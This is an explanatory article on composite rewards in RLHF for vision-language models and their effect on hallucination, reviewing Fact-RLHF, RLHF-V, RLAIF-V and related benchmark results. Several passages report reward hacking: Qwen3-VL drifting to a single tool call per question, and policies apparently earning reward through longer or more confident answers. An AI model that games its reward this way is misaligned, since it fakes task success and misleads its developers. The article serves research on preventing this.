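# Composite rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback for vision-language models, and their effect on factual grounding

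## Vision-language models, hallucination and learning from human preferences

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. A common fault is hallucination, in which the model makes a claim that the image does not support, such as mentioning a dog in a photograph of an empty beach. Developers can train against this fault with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the score comes from people's comparisons of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A composite reward adds other signals to that score, most importantly a check of the answer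 against the image.

### How the image reaches the language model

The usual design has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each small patch. A connecting layer, which engineers often call a merger or projector, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then produces the answer. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes a recent example: a two-layer network compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one "visual token", a vector of the same length as those inside the language model. After that step the image has no special status. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL models, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors simply sit in the language model's context like the vector for any other token. (Qwen3-VL also adds visual features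 directly to the first three layers of the language model, so the link there is somewhat tighter.)

The language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the question and the answer so far.

The Qwen team built Qwen3-VL from a vision encoder and a language model that each already worked alone. They first trained only the merger that connects them, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar data, and then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the newer Qwen3.5 models as learning natively from interleaved text, images and video, but their visual tokens still enter the same stream as the words.

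### Answering from habit

This design does not force answers to depend on the image. The language model learned to predict likely words, and the preceding words are often enough for a good guess. After "a kitchen with a stove, a sink and a", "refrigerator" is a likely next word whether or not the photograph shows one. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) attributes this reliance on preceding words to the language model's own pre-training, which uses far more data and computing than any later training that links words to images.

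The Qwen team addressed the problem at two stages of developing Qwen3-VL. When they assembled its reasoning data, they removed every visual mathematics problem that a language model could solve without the picture. During reinforcement learning, they added tasks that provoke wrong guesses, such as counting objects in counter-intuitive scenes and reading complex clock faces, so that the model would unlearn what they call "strong but flawed knowledge priors".

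It is less clear how much of the failure comes from reliance on word associations and how much from poor visual perception. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) points out that most proposed remedies assume the model cannot yet use the visual evidence. Other work finds that models answer from word associations even when the image contradicts them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of these associations. They took 540 images with their original questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image, the hardest of them from the image alone, without any existing text. All eleven models they tested did worse on the hardest set than on the original questions. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%.

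Singla and colleagues read the drop as a sign that models rely on the wording of questions. But when they withheld the images from six open models, accuracy fell to between about 1% and 9%, even on the easy original questions, so the models were using the image on this benchmark. The new questions were also harder (Claude rated the hardest set 4.07 out of 5 for difficulty, against 2.50 for the originals), which could explain part of the drop. It seems safe to conclude only that wording helps models, that the image matters as well, and that accuracy alone does not separate the two effects. Singla and colleagues also note, as a practical point for training, that an ungrounded answer looks the same as a correct one until the image matters.

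### Grounded is not the same as true

"Factual" can mean two things for an answer about a picture. Visual grounding is the property that the answer's claims about the image have support in the image. World accuracy is the truth of claims that go beyond it. Suppose a photograph shows the Sydney Opera House from the water, with one ferry passing in front, and someone asks for a description. Here are three possible answers:

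| Answer | Visually grounded? | True about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Sydney Opera House, designed by Jørn Utzon, with a ferry in front." | Yes | Yes |
| "The Sydney Opera House, designed by Jørn Utzon, with a ferry in front and fireworks overhead." | No: there are no fireworks | Yes |
| "The Sydney Opera House, designed by Frank Lloyd Wright, with a ferry in front." | Yes | No |

An object detector could catch the error about the fireworks but not the one about the architect, and the reverse is true of an encyclopaedia. Naming the building takes both visual evidence and outside knowledge, because the image supports the name only for someone who already knows what the Opera House looks like.

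Human feedback tends to blur the distinction. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, told their annotators that hallucinations are inaccuracies "unsupported by the image content or real-world knowledge", which puts the fireworks and the architect under one heading. (Many papers, the Qwen3-VL report among them, also use "grounding" for localisation, the skill of pointing to an object's place in the image, usually with a box. That is a different matter from whether a sentence is supported.)

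### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard RLHF procedure for text, which Sun and colleagues extended to images with their model LLaVA-RLHF. The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts.

Next comes the reward model, a model that scores answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same image and question, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned model, with an added layer that outputs a single number, r. They assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. The loss for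 one comparison is then

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points below the rejected one, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 points to every answer for a given image and question would not change it. A reward of 3 therefore means only that the answer should be preferred to one with a reward of 2, and has no fixed meaning such as "no hallucinations".

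In the last step the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the name for the model in training. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise

average of r(image, question, answer) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, and β is a number the developers choose. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to an answer, averaged over the policy's own answers. If the policy makes an answer ten times as likely as the reference model does, the log ratio for that answer is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points of reward.

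Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and a policy that wanders too far can collect high scores for text no annotator ever judged. The penalty also keeps answers varied, where otherwise the policy might collapse onto a few that score well. They show as well what the ideal solution looks like:

π*(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(r / β)

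If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, the ratio of their probabilities is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. The penalty can preserve hallucinations because it discourages changes to the reference model's bad habits as well as its good ones. If the reference model mentions a refrigerator in most descriptions of kitchens, moving away from that habit is penalized as much as moving away from correct grammar, and the reward has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

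### PPO, GRPO and DPO

An algorithm uses the reward, a score of how good an answer was, to update the model. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, explains that the main algorithms differ in how they estimate an answer's "advantage" (how much better it is than average) and in how they keep each update small. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) describes how this applies to models that take images. The state at each step is the image, the question and the tokens so far, and the model's action is to choose the next token.

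*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward the policy will collect from a given point. The advantage is roughly the reward collected beyond that prediction. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy by clipping the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With the usual setting of 0.2, the policy gains nothing from pushing that ratio above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues found an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit. Clipping restrains each step relative to the previous policy, while the KL penalty restrains the total drift from the original model. PPO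 needs considerable memory for language models because the developer has to hold the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function in memory together.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does away with the value function. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

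A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

With four answers that score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every token of the best answer more likely and every token of the worst less likely, including those in any true statements the worst answer contains. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss. Because its only signal is the comparison within the group, GRPO typically needs many more samples per prompt, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025); the DeepSeek team drew 64. If every answer in the group invents the same ferry, all of them lose the same amount of reward and subtracting the mean cancels the loss, so the policy gets no signal to stop inventing the ferry.

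Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the ideal policy around, so that the reward becomes β times the log ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, plus a term that is the same for all answers to one prompt. Put that into the pairwise loss and the shared term cancels:

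loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π_θ(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The developer trains the policy directly on this loss, using a fixed set of preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it learns from binary preferences, whereas reinforcement learning can use a reward that combines many signals. To make DPO reflect several signals, a developer has to build them into the choice of pairs, for example by ranking answers with a combined score and pairing the best with the worst.

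### Why one score is not enough

A reward model learned from preferences can miss an invented object for several reasons. It is a vision-language model, usually related to the one being trained, and may share its weaknesses. In their first experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model "sometimes cannot effectively detect hallucinations". The pairwise loss also trains the reward model to reward any feature that predicts annotators' choices. If annotators mostly choose detailed, confident answers, it can learn to reward detail and confidence, and a false detail then raises the score nearly as much as a true one. Finally, the reward is a single number, so a gain in helpfulness can outweigh an error about the picture.

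Some studies have measured how reliable such scores are. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 expert-annotated pairs of answers and asked vision-language models to pick the better answer in each. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those were the leading models of early 2025, and the pairs also cover reasoning and safety, so the figure is not a current error rate for invented objects. On the narrower task of judging hallucination, a specialised reward model in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly. The remaining errors matter because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers that score well, whatever the reason for the high score.

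Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its training reward without doing the intended task better. The Qwen team saw this when they trained Qwen3-VL to use tools while studying an image. They rewarded correct answers and coherent reasoning, but the model drifted towards making a single tool call per question, whatever the task required. They then added a third reward, based on comparing the number of calls with an estimate of how many the task needed.

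A composite reward applies the same remedy to hallucination. In its general form it is

R = w_p · R_pref + w_g · R_ground − w_b · P_bias

R is the single number the algorithm maximises. R_pref, the preference term, is a score learned from comparisons or ratings of answers. R_ground, the grounding term, rewards agreement with the image or dependence on it. It comes from a verifier that checks answers during training, which can be a rule, a keyword match, an object detector or a judging model. P_bias, the bias penalty, lowers the reward for a feature that the other terms wrongly favour, such as length. The weights w_p, w_g and w_b set how much each part counts. The KL penalty is applied separately, outside this formula.

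Made-up scores for the Opera House example show how the weights affect the result. The answer with fireworks reads well and gets 0.8 for preference, but only 0.5 for grounding, and its length brings a bias penalty of 0.3. The plain answer gets 0.6 for preference and 1.0 for grounding, with a penalty of 0.1. With weights of 1 for preference, 1 for grounding and 0.5 for the penalty, the plain answer scores higher, at 1.55 to 1.15. But if the developer sets the grounding weight below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged, the answer with fireworks scores higher, even though the verifier detected the error.

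In the KL-penalised objective, multiplying all three weights by ten has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by ten. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes any common factor from the advantages. The advantages therefore depend only on the weights' relative sizes and on how the reward terms vary among answers to the same prompt.

### Three benchmarks

Researchers often report progress against hallucination on three benchmarks. POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall). Higher scores are better. *H-POPE* (2024) contrasts POPE with CHAIR, which evaluates descriptions that the model writes freely. CHAIR measures the share of named objects that are not in the image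 and the share of captions that contain any such object, so lower scores are better. MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built for LLaVA-RLHF, has 96 open questions about images, and a language model grades the answers for hallucination.

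## A complete composite reward: Factually Augmented RLHF

Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF in September 2023 and presented it as the first large vision-language model trained with RLHF. Their method, Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), had every part of a composite reward: a preference term, checks against known facts about the image, a length penalty and a KL penalty. Newer models have long surpassed LLaVA-RLHF, but it remains a useful case because its developers published the weight of each term and an ablation, a comparison of versions with parts left out.

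### The training data

Sun and colleagues started with LLaVA, an early open model that joins the CLIP vision encoder to the language model Vicuna. LLaVA learned from about 150,000 conversations that GPT-4 had written from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. Some of these conversations did not match their images. Sun and colleagues kept 98,000 conversations for fine-tuning and added 122,000 examples from datasets with human annotations: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k. They named the fine-tuned model LLaVA-SFT+.

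To produce the preference data, the fine-tuned model generated new versions of the last answer in each of another 10,000 LLaVA conversations, and crowdworkers compared these answers in pairs. The comparisons cost about $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each. The instructions told workers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two were tied.

There are signs that the resulting labels carried little information about hallucination. The paper's appendix reprints three worked examples for the crowdworkers. In one, the label marks the first answer as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation describes an error in that answer and calls the second factual. This slip may be only in the appendix and not in what the workers saw. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used 2,200 preferences on hallucination from this data when they compared it with their own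 in *RLHF-V*. If the set contained no others, annotators decided most of the 10,000 comparisons on helpfulness. Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model on both kinds of judgement. They considered a separate model for honesty but left it for later work.

### What went into the reward

The reward model started as a copy of the 13B fine-tuned model, even when the policy had only 7B parameters. Its input included the image, the question, the answer and a block of text labelled "Factual Information". For most questions, this block held five human-written captions of the image from the COCO dataset. For A-OKVQA questions, it held three written rationales for the correct answer, which can include knowledge from outside the picture. The reward model received this text both when it was trained on the comparisons and when it scored answers during reinforcement learning, but the policy never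 did, so the finished model needs no captions.

The captions let the reward model check part of an answer by reading. A reward model with poor vision may not detect that a ferry is absent from the photograph, but it can still detect that none of the five captions mentions one. It has to learn this check from the comparisons, where answers that conflict with the captions presumably lose more often. The check is also incomplete because five short captions leave out most of the background, so a true detail that no caption mentions can look the same as an invented one.

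The captions are therefore not a separate grounding term. They change the input to the preference term, and a developer cannot give them more weight without giving more weight to everything else the reward model has learned. The separate grounding term is a score for choosing the right option, and it applies only to questions with a fixed answer. With the settings from the appendix, the reward is

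R = r(image, facts, question, answer) + 2 · correct + c · (tokens / 896) − 8 · incomplete

Here r is the reward model's score, "correct" is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise, and "incomplete" is 1 for an unfinished answer. The maximum length is 896 tokens. Sun and colleagues call the second term a correctness penalty, although a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns nothing. For two answers to the same question this comes to the same thing. The coefficient c depends on the type of question:

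| Type of question | c | Effect of 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −1.1 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −4.5 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.3 |

These numbers are large compared with the preference term, where a 2-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the answer. On a description question, 45 extra tokens (perhaps two sentences) lower the reward by the same 2 points, so a longer description raises the total reward only if the reward model strongly prefers it. This assumes that the reward model's score is added without rescaling, and Sun and colleagues mention none.

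The length term came from *SALMON* (2023), a method for text-only models with the same first author. *SALMON* gave longer answers to general questions a bonus, with a coefficient of 5.0, because longer answers often examine an issue more fully. It penalized longer answers to reasoning questions, with a coefficient of −2.0. Sun and colleagues reversed both signs. They argue that users may like long answers, but that long answers about images tend to contain more hallucinations. They do not explain the small bonus for reasoning.

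Reinforcement learning used PPO on about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 from LLaVA conversations, 12,000 from A-OKVQA and 10,000 from VQA-v2. Sun and colleagues took only the first question from each conversation, so that errors in GPT-4's earlier replies could not affect the policy. Training made four passes through the prompts, in about 500 steps of 512 answers each, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a KL coefficient of 0.1. At that coefficient, the length penalty for 100 extra tokens on a general question equalled the KL penalty for a total log ratio of 11 between the policy and the reference model, so the KL penalty was weak by comparison.

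Sun and colleagues normalised the advantages across each whole batch. Length affects the reward four times as much on description questions as on general ones, so descriptions may have had an outsized influence on the updates. The value function began as a copy of the 13B reward model. To fit all four models on one GPU, Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The LLaVA-RLHF code repository lists eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

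### What the ablation found

The ablation compares versions of the 7B policy on POPE, MMHal-Bench and two broader benchmarks, MMBench and LLaVA-Bench. MMBench has 2,974 multiple-choice questions on general visual ability. LLaVA-Bench has 90 open questions. GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the policy's score is its rating as a percentage of the rating GPT-4 gives to answers by a text-only GPT-4. Of the four benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench comes closest to measuring general preference.

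| Training of the 7B policy | MMBench | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA fine-tuning | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning with the added data | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Then plain RLHF, 7B reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Then plain RLHF, 13B reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Then Fact-RLHF, 13B reward model | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

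Plain RLHF with the 13B reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.1 points but lowered the MMBench score by 3.2. The gain on LLaVA-Bench depended on the size of the reward model, since the 7B one added only 1.5 points. Even with the 13B model, neither hallucination score visibly improved, although annotators had instructions to put honesty first.

Sun and colleagues think the policy learned to score higher on the plain reward model by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. That is plausible, but they give no answer lengths for any version, so the explanation is untested. There are hints that even Fact-RLHF did not fully fix the problem. In one of the paper's showcase examples, the question is where a photograph was taken, and the human reference answer infers an airport in Houston from a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The fine-tuned model says in one sentence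 that it is the Houston airport, while LLaVA-RLHF writes three sentences and names the George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Houston has two large airports, so unless the photograph shows more than the sign, the name is a guess. Yu and colleagues likewise found LLaVA-RLHF "far more engaging" than their own model on short questions, but prone to lengthy and less relevant additions.

Fact-RLHF raised MMHal-Bench from 1.8 to 2.1 and recovered most of the loss on MMBench. Its further gain on LLaVA-Bench was small, and POPE fell by 1.2 points. Sun and colleagues added the captions, the correctness score and the length penalty together, so the effect of each can't be determined from the ablation. The correctness score may have helped on MMBench, since both involve multiple-choice questions, and the length penalty or the captions may have helped on MMHal-Bench. Testing these guesses would take at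 least three more training runs, each leaving out one part.

The gain on MMHal-Bench is also weaker evidence of reduced hallucination than it appears, because the grading scale combines hallucination with informativeness. An answer with a hallucination gets 0, 1 or 2, depending on how informative it is, and an answer without one gets 3 to 6. Sun and colleagues separately report the share of answers with a hallucination for the fine-tuned and final models. It went from 67% to 68% at 7B and from 55% to 57% at 13B. On 96 questions, those changes amount to one or two answers, so the rate was essentially flat, and the higher average must come from more informative answers. If plain RLHF made hallucinations more frequent, Fact-RLHF may have reversed that increase, but they report only the average score for plain RLHF, not its hallucination rate.

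Some of the gain may also be due to chance. Most ratings on this scale are far from the average, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 for a mean over 96 questions. A comparison on the same questions would be somewhat more precise, but a difference of 0.3 between two training runs is still weak evidence.

The result on POPE is better than the drop in F1 suggests. The final 7B model answered "yes" to 41.8% of the questions, down from 47.1% after fine-tuning. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so both error rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers. The model wrongly confirmed an absent object about 9% of the time, down from 14%, and wrongly denied a present object about 25% of the time, up from 20%. The 13B model shows the same pattern, with false confirmations down from about 8% to 5% and false denials up from 24% to 27%.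 F1 fell because it counts only correct "yes" answers as successes. If hallucination means claiming things that are not there, the final model hallucinated less on POPE but missed more of what was there. A reward model that penalizes anything missing from five captions could produce such caution, but so could the correctness score on yes/no questions.

### How much of the 60% came from the reward

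The abstract reports "an improvement by 60% on MMHAL-BENCH over other baselines", and the 2024 published version keeps the figure. Neither abstract specifies the baseline. The closest match is in the 7B ablation, where the score rises from 1.3 for the original LLaVA to 1.8 with better fine-tuning data and 2.1 after Fact-RLHF, a total gain of 0.8 points, or 62%. The better data account for 0.5 of those points and Fact-RLHF for 0.3, which is an improvement of about 17% over the model it started from.

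Even this split is uncertain, because the detailed results in the same paper give the original 7B model 1.55 instead of 1.3:

| Model | 7B score | 7B hallucination rate | 13B score | 13B hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.55 | 76% | 1.11 | 84% |
| After better fine-tuning | 1.76 | 67% | 2.43 | 55% |
| After Fact-RLHF | 2.05 | 68% | 2.53 | 57% |

On these figures, the total improvement at 7B is 32%, and Fact-RLHF accounts for a little more than half of it. At 13B the score more than doubles, but fine-tuning accounts for 1.32 of the 1.42 points gained. At both sizes, the fall in the hallucination rate came entirely from fine-tuning. The original LLaVA is also an easy baseline, because Sun and colleagues selected benchmark questions that would make LLaVA-13B hallucinate. The 13B LLaVA-RLHF scores 18% higher than InstructBLIP-13B, the best rival in their table at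 2.14.

Other results in the paper support the importance of the fine-tuning data. When Sun and colleagues added only the VQA-v2 yes/no questions to the original LLaVA data, the 7B model scored 2.0 on MMHal-Bench, almost as high as with the full method. But its LLaVA-Bench score fell sharply to 30.4, probably because the model had learned to answer in very few words. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench. The full mixture of fine-tuning data avoided this drop. Yu and colleagues saw a related effect in a different model, Muffin, where fine-tuning on VQA-v2 alone cut the share of answers in which human judges found a hallucination from 74.7% to 65.1%.

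Sun and colleagues also used their reward model to filter the LLaVA training conversations, discarding 30%, 50% or 70% of them and fine-tuning a new model on the rest. Scores on MMHal-Bench, POPE and MMBench barely changed, although a reward model that reliably detected hallucinations should have removed many of the conversations that teach a model to hallucinate. They suggest that their reward model may have been too weak, or that fine-tuning cannot help much here because it never shows the model which of its own answers are wrong.

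### Later tests of LLaVA-RLHF

Independent tests soon gave mixed results. When Yu and colleagues had people mark hallucinations in answers to 146 prompts, 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers contained at least one, compared with 80.8% for the original LLaVA and 61.0% for LLaVA-1.5, a successor with better fine-tuning and no preference training. They also checked detailed image descriptions automatically against lists of the objects in each image. LLaVA-RLHF did better than LLaVA-1.5 on this test, with errors in 38.1% of descriptions compared with 46.3%. The length penalty was heaviest on detailed descriptions, so it may have helped there.

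Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) re-tested the official models in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*. On MMHal-Bench, the 7B LLaVA-RLHF scored 2.06 with a hallucination rate of 64%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.22 with 57%. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, their rates were 42.5% and 32.5%, respectively. Lim and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF as an addition to LLaVA-1.5, but it was built from LLaVA-SFT+, a different model with different training data and, at 7B, lower image resolution. The comparison therefore shows that a better-built base model can beat an older one with a composite reward, but not that Fact-RLHF did harm, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

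Later base models are even further ahead. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL scored 2.94 on MMHal-Bench before any extra training to reduce hallucination. Scores from different years may come from different versions of the GPT-4 judge, however. On POPE's hardest questions, *SHIELD* (2025) gives Qwen3-VL-8B an F1 of 85.8, while the 7B LLaVA-RLHF scored 79.5. The human comparisons are still in use. *DA-DPO* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 on them to test a newer form of preference optimisation.

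## Turning human and AI preferences into a score

A comparison between two whole answers gives little information about either. If an annotator prefers one description of a street to another, the label does not show which of a dozen claims decided the choice, so training has to infer this from many labels. In their work on RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts: behaviour that people want, such as accuracy; superficial features that happen to accompany it, such as certain words; and random differences in phrasing. Learning the superficial features can lead to reward hacking, and the random differences increase the number of labels needed. Yu and colleagues also observed that annotators often disagreed about two long answers when each had its own merits and errors.

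### Correcting answers instead of ranking them

For RLHF-V, annotators read a single answer and rewrote the parts that were wrong. In the paper's main example, a model describing a clock tower gave the time as about 11:20, put some flags in the top left corner and mentioned people scattered through the scene. The annotator changed the time to 15:26, moved the flags to the top right and replaced the people with trees behind the buildings. The corrected text became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. Because the annotator left everything else alone, the two differ almost only in their claims about the image.

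Yu and colleagues collected about 1,400 of these corrections, all to answers by Muffin, the model they later trained. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes.

They trained Muffin with a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so each token counts equally. The variant replaces the sum with a weighted average:

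log π(answer) = (1/N) · [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected tokens, with γ set to 5. If 10 tokens in an 80-token answer are corrections, they have 12.5% of the weight in ordinary DPO and 42% with this weighting. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

The abstract reports that RLHF-V cut the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. That is a relative figure, and it covers invented or wrong objects only. The ablation gives a fuller picture. It shows the percentage of answers to 146 prompts in which human judges found each kind of error:

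| Training | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on VQA-v2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then corrections with weighted segments | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Half of the 19.2-point fall in the overall rate came from fine-tuning on human-annotated questions before the preference training. For objects, however, the whole improvement came from the corrections. Giving corrected segments extra weight made little difference. The two-point difference amounts to three answers on 146 prompts, and the weighted version did better on positions but worse on numbers.

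The size of the advantage of corrections over rankings is unclear. Yu and colleagues needed about ten times as many rankings from LLaVA-RLHF to match the hallucination rate they got from 200 corrections. However, those rankings compared answers by a different model, while the corrections addressed mistakes made by Muffin, the model they were training. When they used the same corrections to train LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. Some of the advantage may therefore come from showing a model its own errors, in which case developers would need new corrections for each new model.

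Some evidence suggests that the method makes a model less likely to name objects just because they usually appear in a scene. Yu and colleagues took the ten most frequent objects in living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, and measured how much more often a model hallucinated them in pictures of those scenes than elsewhere. The increase averaged 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V. They give no figure for the base model, Muffin, before training, so RLHF-V's low number could partly come from Muffin itself.

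### Preference training without an explicit reward

Despite its name, RLHF-V uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, though *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) lists it among methods that train a reward model to guide the policy. Much of the work called RLHF for vision-language models likewise uses DPO or a variant of it. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), Zang, Dong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good multimodal reward models, which left researchers with few alternatives.

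In a DPO method, grounding depends on the choice of pairs, because there is no separate grounding term to weight. If the rejected answers contain claims that the image does not support and the chosen answers do not, training makes such claims less likely. To put more emphasis on grounding, a developer has to find different pairs or change how much each pair counts, as Yu and colleagues did with segments. Because the pairs are fixed, the policy gets no correction for new kinds of error it picks up during training.

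### Feedback from other models

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so many developers have a model judge answers instead. For VLFeedback, a dataset of about 80,000 examples, a strong vision-language model rated answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The developers used these ratings to train the model Silkie. Separate ratings show why one answer is better than another, but DPO needs a single ranking. If developers add the ratings together to get one, a helpful answer with an invented detail can again rank above a plainer answer without it.

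*RoVRM*, by Wang, Gan and colleagues, lists results for Silkie and for Qwen-VL-Chat, the model Silkie was trained from. Silkie hallucinated modestly less often. On MMHal-Bench it did so in 32.3% of its answers, compared with 38.5% for Qwen-VL-Chat, a difference of six answers out of 96. On AMBER the rates were 28.4% and 31.0%. But on MM-Instruct, a judge preferred Silkie's answers to those of LLaVA-1.5-13B only 63.6% of the time, compared with 73.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat.

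RLAIF-V uses a model to split each answer into single claims, and an open-source model then checks each claim against the image. For the answer about the Sydney Opera House with fireworks overhead, the judge would check the building, the ferry and the fireworks separately, and only the fireworks would fail. When two answers are paired, the one with fewer failed claims can then serve as the chosen answer. (Another method, ViGoR, scores each sentence instead.) Checking a single claim is a narrow task, which should suit a judge with limited ability. But the judge can share blind spots with the model being trained, and checking only stated claims doesn't penalize an answer for what it leaves out.

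In practice the omissions seem to have been small. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO on about 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V and tested it on AMBER, which also measures coverage, the share of an image's objects that a description mentions:

| Model and training | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 50.3% |
| 7B, DPO on the pairs | 22.2% | 49.6% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning with a reward model from the same pairs | 29.1% | 49.1% |
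| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 37.2% | 50.6% |
| 13B, DPO on the pairs | 15.7% | 49.2% |
| 13B, reinforcement learning with a reward model from the same pairs | 23.2% | 41.1% |

DPO did better than reinforcement learning at both sizes. This counts against Zang and colleagues' suggestion that DPO may be a weaker substitute that people use because they lack a good reward model. It is only one comparison, and the reinforcement learning used prompts from another dataset. Still, it shows that an explicit reward does not guarantee better grounding, even when both methods learn from the same preferences.

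### MM-RLHF: 120,000 human comparisons

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest human annotation effort among these datasets. The paper argues that models are still too poor at judging close pairs to replace people. In one example, a geometry problem does not give enough information to find the requested length. GPT-4o gave the highest rank to an answer that calculated a length anyway, while the human annotators noticed that the problem had no solution.

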